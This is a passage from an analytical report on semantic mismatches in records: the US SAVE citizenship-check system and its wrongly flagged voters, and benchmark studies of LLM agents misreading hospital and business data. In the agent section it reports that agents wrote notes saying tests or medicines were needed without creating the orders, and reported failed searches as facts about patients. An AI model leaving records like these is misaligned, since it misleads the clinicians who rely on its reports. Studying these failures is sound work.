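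3. If the code is A, SAVE reports a citizen and the check ends.
4. If SSA's record doesn't confirm citizenship but a DHS number for the person is available, SAVE searches 16 more government systems. If those don't confirm it either, an analyst reviews the case by hand.
5. If no DHS number is available, SAVE ends the automatic search and asks the state to supply one. States often don't have this number, so they have to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

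The code records what SSA knew when it last updated the person's file. New citizens don't have to tell SSA about the change until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who got a Social Security number as a foreign student at 20 and became a citizen at 35 could still have code E at 60. An outdated code matters less for SSA's own work, because SSA can correct it when the person claims benefits, but a state has no similar opportunity when it checks its voter roll.

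The fields SSA returns also don't include the date it recorded the code, so SAVE cannot use them to determine whether a B is a month old or thirty years old. A reader can easily mistake a past status for a current one, so this is a semantic mismatch and not just a stale value.

An A is probably still right after decades because few Americans lose their citizenship, but a B becomes less reliable every year because immigrants often become citizens. The sensible rule is therefore to accept an A and investigate any other answer, which is roughly what SAVE does when it has a DHS number.

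US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that runs SAVE, also grants citizenship to immigrants, so it usually has the newer record. But the automatic search doesn't reach that record if neither the state nor SSA has the person's DHS number. In internal privacy reviews in July and September 2025, DHS staff wrote that shortfalls in the accuracy of SSA's citizenship data "could cause incomplete or false results".

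### From "cannot confirm" to "noncitizen"

The Department of Justice argues that when SAVE doesn't confirm someone's citizenship, the result means only that the federal government couldn't confirm it, not that the person isn't a citizen. Under their agreements with DHS, states must then seek more evidence, and must give the voter notice and a hearing or other due process before removing them. The department maintains that the state is responsible if a voter wrongly loses their registration.

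That is a fair description of the design, but officials often left out the caution when they passed the answer on. One Texas voter received a notice that SAVE records showed they were not a US citizen. In Missouri, the secretary of state's office told clerks to bar flagged voters temporarily before anyone had verified the result. The Texas Tribune reports that when Secretary of State Denny Hoskins was asked whether this was a problem, he said it was a "good point". According to the same article, DHS also receives the names of flagged voters for possible criminal investigation.

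Federal officials also dropped the qualification. In 2025, Harmeet Dhillon of the Justice Department spoke of several thousand noncitizens on the voter rolls. When NPR asked whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens, for *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025), the department declined to comment and USCIS did not answer the question.

### How many citizens SAVE flagged

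By the government's count, SAVE has confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens since May 2025 and flagged 28,635, or about 0.04%, as potential noncitizens. ProPublica reports lower rates in two early checks, with 2,724 flags among Texas's 18 million voters and 390 among Louisiana's 2.8 million, or about 0.015% in each state.

The share of flags that were wrong is much higher. In Travis County, Texas, a local investigation found that 25% of the people flagged had already proved their citizenship. That figure excludes any citizens who had not yet done so. In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters, and more than half were citizens. One of them had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from a county employee, whose initials were on his registration form.

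Two counties may not be typical, but a broader examination published on 7 December 2026 found that 22% of the flagged people it covered were citizens (News From The States, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters*, 2026; Stella, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*, 2026). If that share held for all 28,635 flags, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about 6,300 citizens. The Washington Times (2026) also put the number in the thousands after USCIS gave Congress a slightly lower accuracy rate in the spring.

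Even the 22% may be too low if it counts only people confirmed as citizens. A flagged voter who never answers the letter may be a noncitizen, or a citizen who moved or threw the letter away. The League of Women Voters, which sued over SAVE, identified four members in Texas, all naturalised citizens, whom the state had asked for proof of citizenship. Two sent it and stayed on the rolls. The other two, including Anthony Nel, were still off the rolls when they gave evidence.

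An error rate of 6,300 in 65 million is about one in 10,000, so an official could truthfully describe SAVE as 99.99% accurate even though more than a fifth of its flags were wrong. Most of those 65 million voters were probably born in the US, and SSA rarely needs to change their codes. A naturalised voter needs to know how many naturalised citizens have an outdated code, which neither the 99.99% nor the 22% measures.

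The Department of Justice also points out that the old SAVE was worse at confirming citizenship. It required a DHS number, which people born in the US generally don't have. The comparison is reasonable, but the old version accepted only one name at a time, so a state could hardly have run 18 million voters through it. A more accurate system can still produce more errors if agencies use it far more often. Federal agencies have also sent SAVE more than 298 million requests, mostly by Social Security number and in bulk, and the figures for voters don't show how often those checks failed to confirm a citizen.

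### The court rulings of 2026

In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the expanded SAVE was unlawful, mainly because of how SSA and DHS had shared personal data. She did not decide a separate claim that the records were too inaccurate. DHS switched off the new features, then restored some for four states because of a court order in Florida. In early September, an appeals court refused to suspend Sooknanan's ruling but ordered a faster schedule for the appeal, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*.

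On 25 September, the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the expanded system while the case continues (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). The vote was 6–3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). The majority accepted that a naturalised voter in Louisiana had an outdated SSA record and would probably have had to prove her citizenship again, which was enough to let the plaintiffs sue. However, the majority thought a 1996 immigration law probably permitted the data sharing.

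In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens who might lose their registrations (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026). Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election, but the government argues that this rule doesn't protect noncitizens. The majority noted that states could still use SAVE for individual inquiries before the November midterms. None of these rulings settles whether SSA's citizenship code is accurate enough for checking voters.

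### Who could notice, and who had to correct the error

In both programmes, the person the data described was often the first who could recognise the error, like the VA patient who knew that prednisone was missing from the list. Robodebt recipients knew which months they had worked, and naturalised voters know that they are citizens. A county clerk may also have a copy of a voter's proof of citizenship, and the Boone County clerk could check the flags against her own files. A Robodebt official with only the yearly figure had no such record and would have had to ask the employer.

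Both programmes also left the affected person to supply the evidence. This was usually harder for Robodebt recipients, who might need a year's worth of old payslips to disprove one debt. A voter needs only one document, such as a naturalisation certificate, but Texas allows 30 days to send it. Missing that deadline can prevent someone from voting, which a state cannot remedy afterwards, whereas the Australian government could refund a false debt years later.

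The Australian government stopped using averages almost five years after the pilot, and some recipients were still waiting for compensation more than eleven years after the pilot began. People discovered SAVE's errors sooner. A county clerk found some within about six months of the expansion, although the 22% figure came only after a year and a half.

A voter can clear a wrong flag in days by sending proof to the state. But the procedure in the court record has no step for passing that proof on to SSA, so the old code probably stays until the voter contacts SSA directly. The next agency to check the same person, perhaps for a commercial driver's licence, could then get the same wrong answer.

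## How AI agents handle fields whose meaning varies

SAVE follows the same steps for every voter, so it treats every outdated citizenship code the same way. An agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can try a different query if a result seems wrong. This freedom could help it notice a misleading field that a fixed program would accept, or lead it to misread a field that a fixed program would have handled correctly.

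Companies already use such agents to search their own data. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Uber's QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and thousands of OpenAI's employees use an internal agent that covers 70,000 datasets. Both agents answer questions, and presumably an employee decides what to do with the answer. Both work inside one company, where staff can often find the team that created a field and ask what it means.

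An agent that reads other institutions' records can't rely on that. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, report that agents are beginning to interact across organisations. The software around the model determines which actions an agent can take without a person's approval. In one of the tests described below, agents wrote prescriptions and referrals into a copy of an EHR without needing approval.

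Companies have since released stronger models than any in these tests, so the best current agents would probably score higher. The ways the agents failed are more informative than their scores.

### Seventy-seven prescriptions and no famotidine

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real hospital patients, using anonymised records in FHIR format. The average patient had about 9,000 FHIR resources, too many for the models to read at once. Agents therefore had to retrieve the relevant resources and then interpret them, and the researchers scored the two steps separately.

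One question was how often doctors had prescribed famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, during a patient's last hospital visit. The agent went about it like this:

1. It retrieved 4 records of hospital visits and 77 prescriptions, which were the right resources.
2. It wrote a short program to count the prescriptions from the last visit that had famotidine in the field "medicationCodeableConcept".
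3. The program found none, and the agent answered 0. The correct answer was 1.

A FHIR prescription can contain the medicine's code itself or point to a separate resource that describes the medicine. All 77 of the patient's prescriptions pointed to a separate resource, but the agent looked only for a code in the prescription. It interpreted the empty field as meaning that the patient had not received the drug, which is an absence mismatch. The error was silent because many hospital patients never get famotidine, so the answer was plausible. The agent also couldn't treat every empty result as suspicious, because an empty result was correct for about 24% of the questions. But it could have checked how many of the 77 prescriptions had anything in that field. None did, suggesting that the medicines were recorded elsewhere, since every prescription is for some medicine.

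Another agent failed at the retrieval step. Asked when a patient's breathing rate had first been below 23 that day, it searched for the LOINC code 9279-1, but the hospital's data used a local code, 220210, with the label "Respiratory Rate". The search returned nothing, and the agent concluded that nobody had recorded such a value, although there was a reading of 21 at two in the morning. The agent reported its failed search as a fact about the patient, which would mislead a doctor just as the famotidine answer would. The remedies differ because a search by label would have found the breathing rate, while the famotidine agent already had everything it needed.

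The best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 50% of the questions correctly, and agents with three other models scored 44–47%. On average, the best agent retrieved 68% of the resources it needed, and the missing resources led to many of its errors. But agents were often wrong even when they had retrieved everything relevant and little else.

Letting the o4-mini agent write programs raised its score from 20% to 50%, but the famotidine error shows a drawback. A program applies one wrong assumption to all 77 prescriptions at once, whereas a person reading them one by one would soon see where the names were.

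### Success once and success every time

A single score doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again at the same task. In *From Conversation to Query Execution*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) ran each of 366 tasks five times. Their test, EHR-ChatQA, has an agent talk with a simulated user and query a hospital database whose terms differ from the user's. The user may ask about Lopressor when the database has only "metoprolol tartrate".

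The test uses two databases that record prescriptions differently. One comes from a single medical centre and splits a prescription into name, dose and unit. The other comes from several US hospitals and may put everything in one string, such as "clopidogrel bisulfate 75 mg po tabs". Each task involves only one database, so no agent had to reconcile the two. The researchers also renamed the tables and columns, because leading models had memorised the originals. A test on a well-known public database can therefore overstate how well an agent will handle unfamiliar ones in practice.

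*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 longer tasks, adapted from real consultations between family doctors and specialists and using patient records from Stanford. An agent had to find the relevant data, interpret them, enter orders and write a note. Each task required 27 tool calls on average, where a tool call is one request to the EHR or another program.

| Test | Model | Average success | At least one success | Success every time |
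|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-ChatQA, user adds conditions | o4-mini | 81.3% | 96.5% of tasks (5 runs) | 57.7% |
| EHR-ChatQA, user changes the goal | o4-mini | 35.8% | 66.2% (5 runs) | 7.5% |
| PhysicianBench | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% (3 runs) | 28.0% |

If o4-mini had an 81.3% chance of success on every task in the first row, it would succeed in all five runs on about 36% of tasks (0.813⁵). It did so on 57.7%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 would succeed in all three runs on about 10% of the PhysicianBench tasks, but it did so on 28%. The agents must therefore get some tasks right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Rerunning an agent and comparing its answers will expose only the errors that vary between runs.

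Agents often failed the same task repeatedly because they hadn't matched different terms for the same thing. Lee, Chay and colleagues examined tasks that o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in all five runs, and attributed 51.9% of these failures to unmatched terms. One agent searched for warfarin and missed the brand name Coumadin. Others failed to connect "wbc", "white blood cells" and "leukocytes". Another 25.9% came from faulty queries, such as one that used the patient's first hospital visit instead of the first visit for a particular diagnosis. The percentages match 14 and 7 out of 27, so the sample was probably small.

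When an agent failed in only some runs, it had usually lost track of a condition after the user phrased a follow-up question differently. For example, it might report the ages of all patients instead of only those with diabetes. Repeating the run would often reveal this error, but not a missing brand name. Similarly, a second reconciliation from the same data did not reveal the VA patient's missing prednisone.

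Finding data accounted for a small share of agents' failures in PhysicianBench. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints and classified the ones agents failed. Averaged over 12 models, 12.4% of the failures concerned retrieval and 50.4% concerned clinical reasoning, while the rest concerned orders or documentation. Most of the reasoning failures of the two best models were omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan, and wrong conclusions were rare. Some errors concerned what the record contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 said a patient was not taking a certain type of stomach medicine, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole.

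Agents also left misleading records. A common failure was writing in the note that the patient needed a test or medicine without creating the order. The next clinician or agent to read the note could reasonably assume the order existed.

One checkpoint came close to a granularity mismatch. The agent had to recognise that two estimates of a patient's kidney function disagreed because one used creatinine and the other used cystatin C. The benchmark otherwise offered little scope for such conflicts, because all the records came from one institution and the researchers had already mapped them to standard codes. GPT-5.5's score of 46% therefore measures how well it works once someone else has established what the codes mean.

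### Medicine lists and unit conversions

Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested whether the layout of a record affects how well a model lists a patient's active medicines. Pator presented the FHIR prescriptions of 200 synthetic patients as raw data, a table, plain sentences or a timeline. The F1 score combines the share of listed medicines that are right with the share of active medicines that the model lists, and a perfect score is 1.

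Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.72 on the raw data and 0.91 on the sentences. The sentences were easier to read, and they also made the task itself easier because Pator had put the active medicines under their own heading. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, did best on the raw data, scoring 0.996, but fell to 0.87 on the timeline, where it got nothing right for 25 of the patients. Agents that fetch the same prescriptions can therefore give different lists because their developers chose different layouts.

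Pator reports that the models left out medicines more often than they invented them in all 20 combinations of model and layout, but the two rates are equal in five of these, including all four for a model that produced no usable output. The smaller models also missed more medicines when a patient had more than about 7 to 10. A VA leader's estimate that veterans commonly take 10 to 20 suggests that this problem would be common among them.

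Llama's near-perfect score measures only how well it followed the status field. Pator counted a medicine as active if that field was "active", and told the models to do the same. At VA, the old EHR kept listing medicines as active after clinicians had stopped them, so a model with a perfect score on Pator's test would have repeated those errors.

A model can also read a value correctly but mistake its unit. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, had models work through 940 medical calculations, such as estimates of kidney function. In one example, a model enters a creatinine of 134 µmol/L into a formula as 134 mg/dL, which would make a man with moderately reduced kidney function appear to have none.

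They counted such errors for Llama-3.1-8B, an older and fairly small model, under several conditions:

| Help given to the model | Unit-conversion errors | Arithmetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| None, only step-by-step reasoning | 204 | 426 |
| Running code | 181 | 91 |
| The correct formula | 107 | 318 |
| Both | 83 | 74 |

Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors. A program will divide a number by 88.4 correctly if instructed to, but it can't detect that the number needs dividing. Supplying the formula helped more, perhaps because a complete formula includes the expected unit.

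The true number of unit errors may be higher, because Wang and colleagues' scheme lists reading µmol/L as mg/dL both as a failed conversion and as a value wrongly taken from the patient's notes. Errors of the second type fell only from 301 to 237. An LLM classified the errors, and on most error types it agreed with medical experts about three-quarters of the time. In the creatinine example, the notes gave the unit. A model that misses a stated unit is unlikely to do better when an interface has dropped the unit.

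### Questions that span several databases

The clinical tests each used one collection of records at a time. Ma and colleagues created DataAgentBench, a test whose questions each require at least two databases. They interviewed six companies developing data agents, one of them in health care, then wrote 104 questions that reproduce the difficulties the companies described.

One difficulty is that databases label the same thing differently. An agent might have to realise that "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another are the same book. Another difficulty is that the agent may need knowledge that the data don't contain. To measure how much a share price fluctuates, for example, it must use prices adjusted for stock splits. Raw prices from before and after a split have the same field name and currency but are not comparable, like creatinine results from before and after the change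 of method.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. No agent got more than 70% of the questions right, even when a question counted as right if any of five attempts succeeded. These figures may be slightly too high, because the scoring program accepted any response that contained the right answer, even if it also contained wrong information.

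Of the wrong answers, only 11% came from choosing the wrong data, while 31% came from a plan that could not have worked and 57% from a sound plan that the agent carried out badly. One agent searched medical records for "MALE", which also occurs inside "FEMALE", and so recorded the wrong sex for women. GPT-5 classified the errors, and a human reviewer agreed with it completely on 20 of 30 examples, so the exact shares are uncertain. The three causes ranked in the same order when another model repeated the classification.

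*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026), published in October, tested the newest models of any study discussed here, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents had to pick the right databases from a catalogue of 11 to 166. In one task, a film in one database has the same title as a song in another, and the agent must use the film's title to find the song and count the types of vocals recorded for it.

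GPT-5.6 Sol picked exactly the right databases for 60.55% of the 815 tasks, the best result. Agents succeeded less often at each later step. In one set-up, Claude Opus 5 chose the right databases for the equivalent of 482.5 tasks, also worked out how they fitted together for 282, and completed 94. (Each ambiguous task has two possible meanings, and each meaning counts as half a task.) The best agent in any set-up completed 16.99% of the tasks, and only when it could ask a clarifying question.

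This figure is much lower than 57%, but the tasks are different, so it doesn't mean that the newer models are worse. Luo and colleagues also admit that some of their requests left out conditions on which the correct answer depended, and no agent could have guessed those. The study does show that an agent can find the right sources and still fail to combine them.

Neither benchmark quite tests the problem that hospitals have. The mismatched book numbers are different labels for the same thing, and an agent that fails to match them tends to get too few results. A semantic mismatch more often involves one label for different things, such as a shared troponin code, and the two sets of results join without difficulty.

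### Queries that run and compute the wrong thing

In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) looked only at queries that ran without an error. They gave 236 requests about finance, personnel and public safety to an agent based on GPT-4o, along with field descriptions, statistics and sample values. In 153 cases (65%), the agent computed something other than what the request meant.

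| What the request depended on | Request | What the agent used | Share of the 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison | Severe collisions | At least 10 people injured | 28% |
| A pattern over time | Sustained negative balance | Any balance below zero | 26% |
| An official rule | Reportable incidents | A limit inferred from the data | 19% |
| The role of a field | Most demanding job titles | Most frequent job titles | 14% |
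| A derived quantity | Junctions with the highest fatality rate | Junctions with the most deaths | 13% |

All of these produce a believable list. A busy junction with many deaths looks like a reasonable answer to a question about fatality rates, even if a driver is safer there than at a quiet junction. Treating a single negative balance as a sustained one also resembles Robodebt's error, since both use a figure for one period as if it applied to another.

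The 65% is open to dispute because the researchers judged what each request meant. For "unusually large withdrawals", they reject the agent's fixed limit of 10,000 and prefer anything more than two standard deviations above the average. That choice is sensible, but someone else could reasonably choose differently. Reportable incidents are a clearer case, because a regulation or policy defines which incidents count, and an agent cannot infer that definition from any amount of data. The rates were similar, at 61% and 68%, on two sets of questions by other researchers. GPT-4o is now an old model, and nobody has repeated the study with a recent one.

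In Mahmud and Kandogan's study, the mismatch was between the user's words and a field, not between two institutions. An agent that works across institutions would face both kinds of mismatch. If two hospitals have different rules for what counts as reportable, an agent that uses the first hospital's definition for both will produce the wrong list for the second.

An agent that stops when it lacks a definition would avoid some of these errors. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, points out that a wrong identifier can produce a valid query with an empty or incorrect result. Ahmed compared a simple agent with one that checked permissions and identifiers first and declined to answer if anything was unclear. The simple agent handled 43% of the questions correctly and the cautious one 95%. This improvement came entirely from refusing to answer, since the two agents were equally accurate,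 at 90%, when both chose to answer. The test had only 21 questions, all on invented data.

### One label in two organisations

Mismatches may be harder to notice when both organisations use agents. In an analysis commissioned by the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute describe "semantic divergence", in which two organisations' agents exchange messages in an agreed format, but a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" means something different to each organisation.

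Suppose a hospital's agent tells an insurer's agent that a scan is "authorised". The hospital means a doctor has signed the order. The insurer uses the word for scans it has agreed to pay for, so its agent skips the usual review and confirms payment. Reid and colleagues classify this as a silent failure because both agents have followed their own organisation's rules and neither has received an error message. They also cite a warning from OWASP, a software-security group, that an attacker could exploit such differences in meaning.

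Neither organisation can inspect the other's agent, and neither can undo a commitment alone once the other has accepted it. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend controls that the organisations have to set up together. Some belong in the agreement between them:

- definitions of important terms, such as "delivery" or "authorise payment"
- joint tests of all the agents together
- a rule for whose interpretation counts in a dispute

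Others belong in the shared software, which can enforce one message format and provide a place for joint tests.

Reid and colleagues concede that systems sharing a common format can still use the same field differently. FHIR has the same limitation. Definitions reduce these differences, but only for the terms that someone thought to define. The interface specification between VA and Oracle failed because nobody had included the expiry of a prescription. Joint tests might have revealed that omission if the testers had followed a prescription past its end date. A rule for disputes is useful for payments, which one side can refund, but less useful for prescriptions, because a patient cannot undo taking the wrong medicine.

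Reid and colleagues analyse the problem carefully, but they do not estimate how often agents misread each other's fields or how much any of these controls would help. They note that different organisations' agents are likely to run on the same few commercial models. The agents might therefore interpret an unfamiliar label the same way, but that shared interpretation could be wrong.

### Whether agents notice more than fixed interfaces

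Agents could plausibly make semantic mismatches rarer. VA's old EHR looked up a wrong drug identifier and made no further checks. An agent could have compared the identifier with the medicine's name, read the interface specification, or checked why a blood thinner and a laxative had the same number. A fixed interface can do this only if a programmer has foreseen the problem.

Some results support this view. When Ma and colleagues withheld all database descriptions, the agents explored the data themselves, making three to nine more tool calls per attempt, and their accuracy fell by at most 5 percentage points. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 made many more tool calls than Claude Opus 4.6 on the tasks where it did better, and its statements were more faithful to the patient's chart.

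Agents can also ask the user for clarification. Luo and colleagues tested this on 105 ambiguous tasks, letting agents ask a simulated user one question per task. Agents found the right databases for 58–61% of tasks, up from 18–20%. When an agent asked, its result changed from wrong to right in over 40% of cases and from right to wrong in about 2%. The simulated user could always answer immediately if the question was about the right point, but a real laboratory might take days to reply or no longer employ anyone who knows the answer.

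Documentation did not consistently help the agents. In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the agents a file of hints describing how the researchers had corrupted the data, which is more than most institutions could provide about their own data. Removing the hints lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 4 points but raised GPT-5.5's by 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 2. The hints sometimes caused errors. One agent had the right answer but changed it after reading a warning that applied to other questions.

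One case, not visible in the averages, is more relevant to semantic mismatch. In a government spending dataset, the researchers swapped similar characters in the award numbers, such as the letter O and the digit 0. With the hint, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about 54 tool calls per attempt as it compared the rows. Without the hint, it made about 39, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's calls fell from 49 to 23. Neither model discovered the corruption without the hint, and both gave wrong answers. They looked for the problem only when told it was there, and an institution that knows about a semantic mismatch can usually fix it.

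Agents' errors are also less regular than those of fixed interfaces. VA's fault occurred whenever the mail-order service processed two or more prescriptions together, so VA could work out which patients were affected. There is no such pattern if an agent misreads a field in two runs out of five, depending on how a nurse phrased the question. A hospital would have to log every run and check each one to find the affected patients.

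On this evidence, agents are better than fixed interfaces at exploring unfamiliar sources and following up doubts. It is not yet clear whether they develop doubts unprompted. Newer models may do so more often, but confirming this would require a test in which the data are misleading and nobody warns the agent.

### Tests with planted faults

Two benchmarks from 2026 deliberately introduce faults. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) added six classes of tool failure to clinical tasks that an agent could complete when its tools worked. With the faults, nine model configurations failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of runs. MedGuard, a software layer that verifies what the agent has read and checks whether an uncertain change to the record took effect, raised safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points.

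These failure rates are high, but they combine all six classes, with no separate figure for well-formed responses that mean something other than what the agent assumes. An agent can recover from many tool failures by retrying, but a misread unit will be the same on the second attempt.

*ToolFailBench* (2026) tests almost the opposite skill. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, a tool returns a value that contradicts the answer a model would probably give without the tool, and the model passes if it uses the tool's value. This is a sensible way to catch models that answer from memory instead of using tool results. But an agent that accepted every tool result would do well on *ToolFailBench* and would also have accepted the 456.56 g/L of urine protein that the doctor in China rightly questioned.

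None of the tests described here, except possibly MedToolFault, gives an agent records from two institutions where the same field means different things. So there is no figure for how often agents would notice such a conflict or act on it.

Researchers could build such a test from cases that hospitals have already documented. An agent might receive a patient's magnesium results from two hospitals, one reporting in mg/dL and the other in mEq/L without stating the unit, and have to decide whether to order a replacement dose. Half the tasks should contain differences that don't matter, such as "ml" and "mL", so that an agent that questions every difference would score badly too. Giving only some agents the laboratories' documentation would show how much reading it helps. The researchers should record whether the agent orders the dose, not just whether it mentions the unit, since agents in PhysicianBench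 often took actions in the EHR that didn't match their notes.

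## Agreeing on meaning before data move: shared codes, unit repair and testing

Institutions can remove many mismatches before an agent, or anyone else, reads the data by agreeing on codes, repairing missing units, and testing whether a record keeps its meaning in the receiving system. These steps take skilled people's time and have worked better for research than for treating patients.

### Code tables from the manufacturers

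US rules require certified EHRs to use LOINC for laboratory tests, but LOINC has more than 104,000 codes, and laboratories have long had difficulty mapping their own tests to them, according to *LOINC implementation approaches in academic medical research centers*. An analyser's manufacturer knows its methods and the kind of result it gives, so the manufacturer could recommend the codes. LIVD is a format for such recommendations, usually a spreadsheet, that lists the tests each instrument can run and the LOINC code for each test.

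LIVD is one of the standards promoted by SHIELD, a partnership to make laboratory data mean the same thing everywhere. According to *Systemic Harmonization and Interoperability Enhancement for Laboratory Data (SHIELD)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency has built up the partnership since 2015 with more than 70 organisations. In 2020 the US health department ordered laboratories to use SHIELD's LIVD table when reporting COVID-19 tests.

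*Encoding laboratory testing data* compared code tables from three manufacturers with the codes five large US medical centres were using. Of 331 tests, 136 (41%) had a different code in the centre's software. One centre accounted for 108 of the 136 mismatches. It had not stated which models of Roche analyser it used, so the researchers could compare its codes only with Roche's tables in general. Without that centre, the rate falls to 21% (28 of 132). The researchers had picked centres with strong IT departments, so other laboratories may do worse.

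The study prints nine examples of mismatches, which differ a good deal in how much they matter:

| Test | Centre's code | Manufacturer's code |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen (two centres) | Mass per volume | Moles per volume |
| Calcium in urine | 24-hour collection | No collection period |
| Cannabinoid screen | A quantity | Present or absent |
| Hepatitis B antibody | A quantity | Present or absent |
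| AST, a liver enzyme (two centres) | No method | Method with added vitamin B6 |
| Prolactin | No method | Immunoassay |
| Hepatitis C antibody | No method | Immunoassay |

The first five mismatches are real conflicts. For example, a urea nitrogen of 14 mg/dL is normal and equals 5 mmol/L, whereas 14 mmol/L is high. In the other four, the centre's code is valid but less specific. Nine examples are too few to show how all 136 divide between these two kinds, but the 41% clearly includes many codes that would not mislead anyone.

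A conflict with the manufacturer's code also doesn't show that the centre's code was wrong. US laboratories generally report urea nitrogen in mg/dL, so the centres' code probably fits the results they send. A laboratory that copied the manufacturer's code but kept its own unit would introduce a mismatch between the two. A manufacturer also can't know whether a patient collected urine for a whole day, which can change the correct code.

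Less specific codes can also cause harm. In FDA's example, an AST test without added vitamin B6 can read too low in patients who lack the vitamin. If the code omits the method, a reader cannot tell whether a low result might have that cause.

FDA cites an evaluation of five health systems, evidently this one, as showing that data kept only 59% of their integrity between the analyser and the laboratory's software. That overstates the finding, because the researchers compared lists of codes and did not trace any results, and the missing 41% includes the harmless differences.

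The study cannot show whether LIVD improves coding, because it did not require the centres to consult the tables. However, the table was compulsory for COVID-19 tests, and 11 of 14 of those codes matched, compared with 184 of 317 for other tests, which hints at a benefit. Staff at the centres also said the tables reduced guesswork.

Using LIVD still means finding and searching spreadsheets by hand. A SHIELD working group wants to put all the entries in one registry, which would also list units that match the manufacturer's instructions (*Laboratory Interoperability Data Registry (LIDR) Working Group*, from the Association of Public Health Laboratories, APHL). In early 2025 the registry was not yet live, according to APHL's *FDA Lab Regulations*. Even a complete registry would not cover every problem in the five centres, because some of their internal test numbers had changed meaning over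 the years.

### Inferring a unit from a whole hospital's results

When data have already been pooled, someone has to repair what the sources left out. The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) collects US health records for research. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, worked on its laboratory table, which held over 3.1 billion records from 55 contributors. Of the contributors' records, 41% had no unit. The team chose 52 measurements that mattered for COVID-19 research and treated each one as follows:

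1. Choose one standard unit.
2. Write a formula to convert every other unit to it.
3. Have clinicians review the formula.
4. Convert the values.
5. Remove any converted value outside an accepted range.

This requires a known unit. If a contributor had sent no units at all for a test, the team compared the contributor's numbers with everyone else's, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any number *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the contributor's results at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share in the pooled results. The test measures the largest gap between the two:

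*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|

*D* is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a hospital's creatinine results have no unit and mostly lie between 60 and 110. *D* is close to 1 when they are compared with results in mg/dL, which are mostly around 1, and close to 0 when they are compared with results in µmol/L, so the hospital almost certainly reports in µmol/L.

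For measurements without missing values, the conversion harmonised 88.1% of values. The comparison supplied a unit for 78.2% of the records that lacked one.

A large set of results can expose a mix-up between magnesium units (mEq/L and mg/dL), which a plausibility check on a single result cannot. If a hospital's typical result is 1.6, the unit is probably mEq/L, because the typical result in mg/dL would be about 1.9. This inference could fail if the hospital's patients had unusually low magnesium, or if the hospital combined results from two laboratories that used different units.

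This method is in regular use. N3C's *Data Life Cycle* describes unit inference and correction as functions of the database that researchers work in. N3C also told contributors about quality problems, and the contributors' data improved afterwards. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* also describes assigning unknown units by comparing distributions. The sources for its kidney disease cohort used up to six units for creatinine.

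N3C's results suggest that a central team with enough data can recover many missing units, though Kesselmeier and colleagues would leave such work to the local centres. The central team has to guess units that the local laboratory could look up, and more than a fifth of the records without a unit still had none afterwards.

### Changing the code to fit the unit

N3C left the test's code alone and worked on its unit. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson also allow for the code being wrong. Their method for cancer data covers 428 LOINC codes and relies on three tables, which list better codes, conversion factors and reasonable ranges:

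1. If the code and unit already fit together, leave the record alone.
2. If the unit doesn't suit the code, look for a code that it does suit. Glucose coded as mass per volume but reported in mmol/L gets the code for moles per volume.
3. Convert the unit to the preferred one, or fill it in if it is missing.
4. Accept a change only if the resulting value is within the reasonable range.
5. If two changes pass, choose the one whose result is closer to the median for that test.

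The last step settles ambiguous cases, such as g/dL on a test normally reported in mg/dL.

The share of records with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%, and the number of codes for which at least 99% of records had the correct unit rose from 125 to 370. But these figures cover only the units, so a record still counts as correct if the method wrongly multiplies its value by 1,000. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson checked that repaired values had the same distribution as values known to be right, which would expose a systematic error but not occasional ones. They report no comparison with the laboratories' original reports.

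The tables also need checking. One printed row converts g/L to mg/dL with a multiplier of 1, when it should be 100. The range check would catch this error for glucose, because 1 g/L would become 1 mg/dL, far below the minimum of 40. It is less likely to catch such errors in tests with wider ranges.

Building the tables took clinical and terminology experts and a very large dataset. ConcertAI developed the method for its own research data and has released a free starter version for 146 codes.

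### When the repair is wrong for one patient

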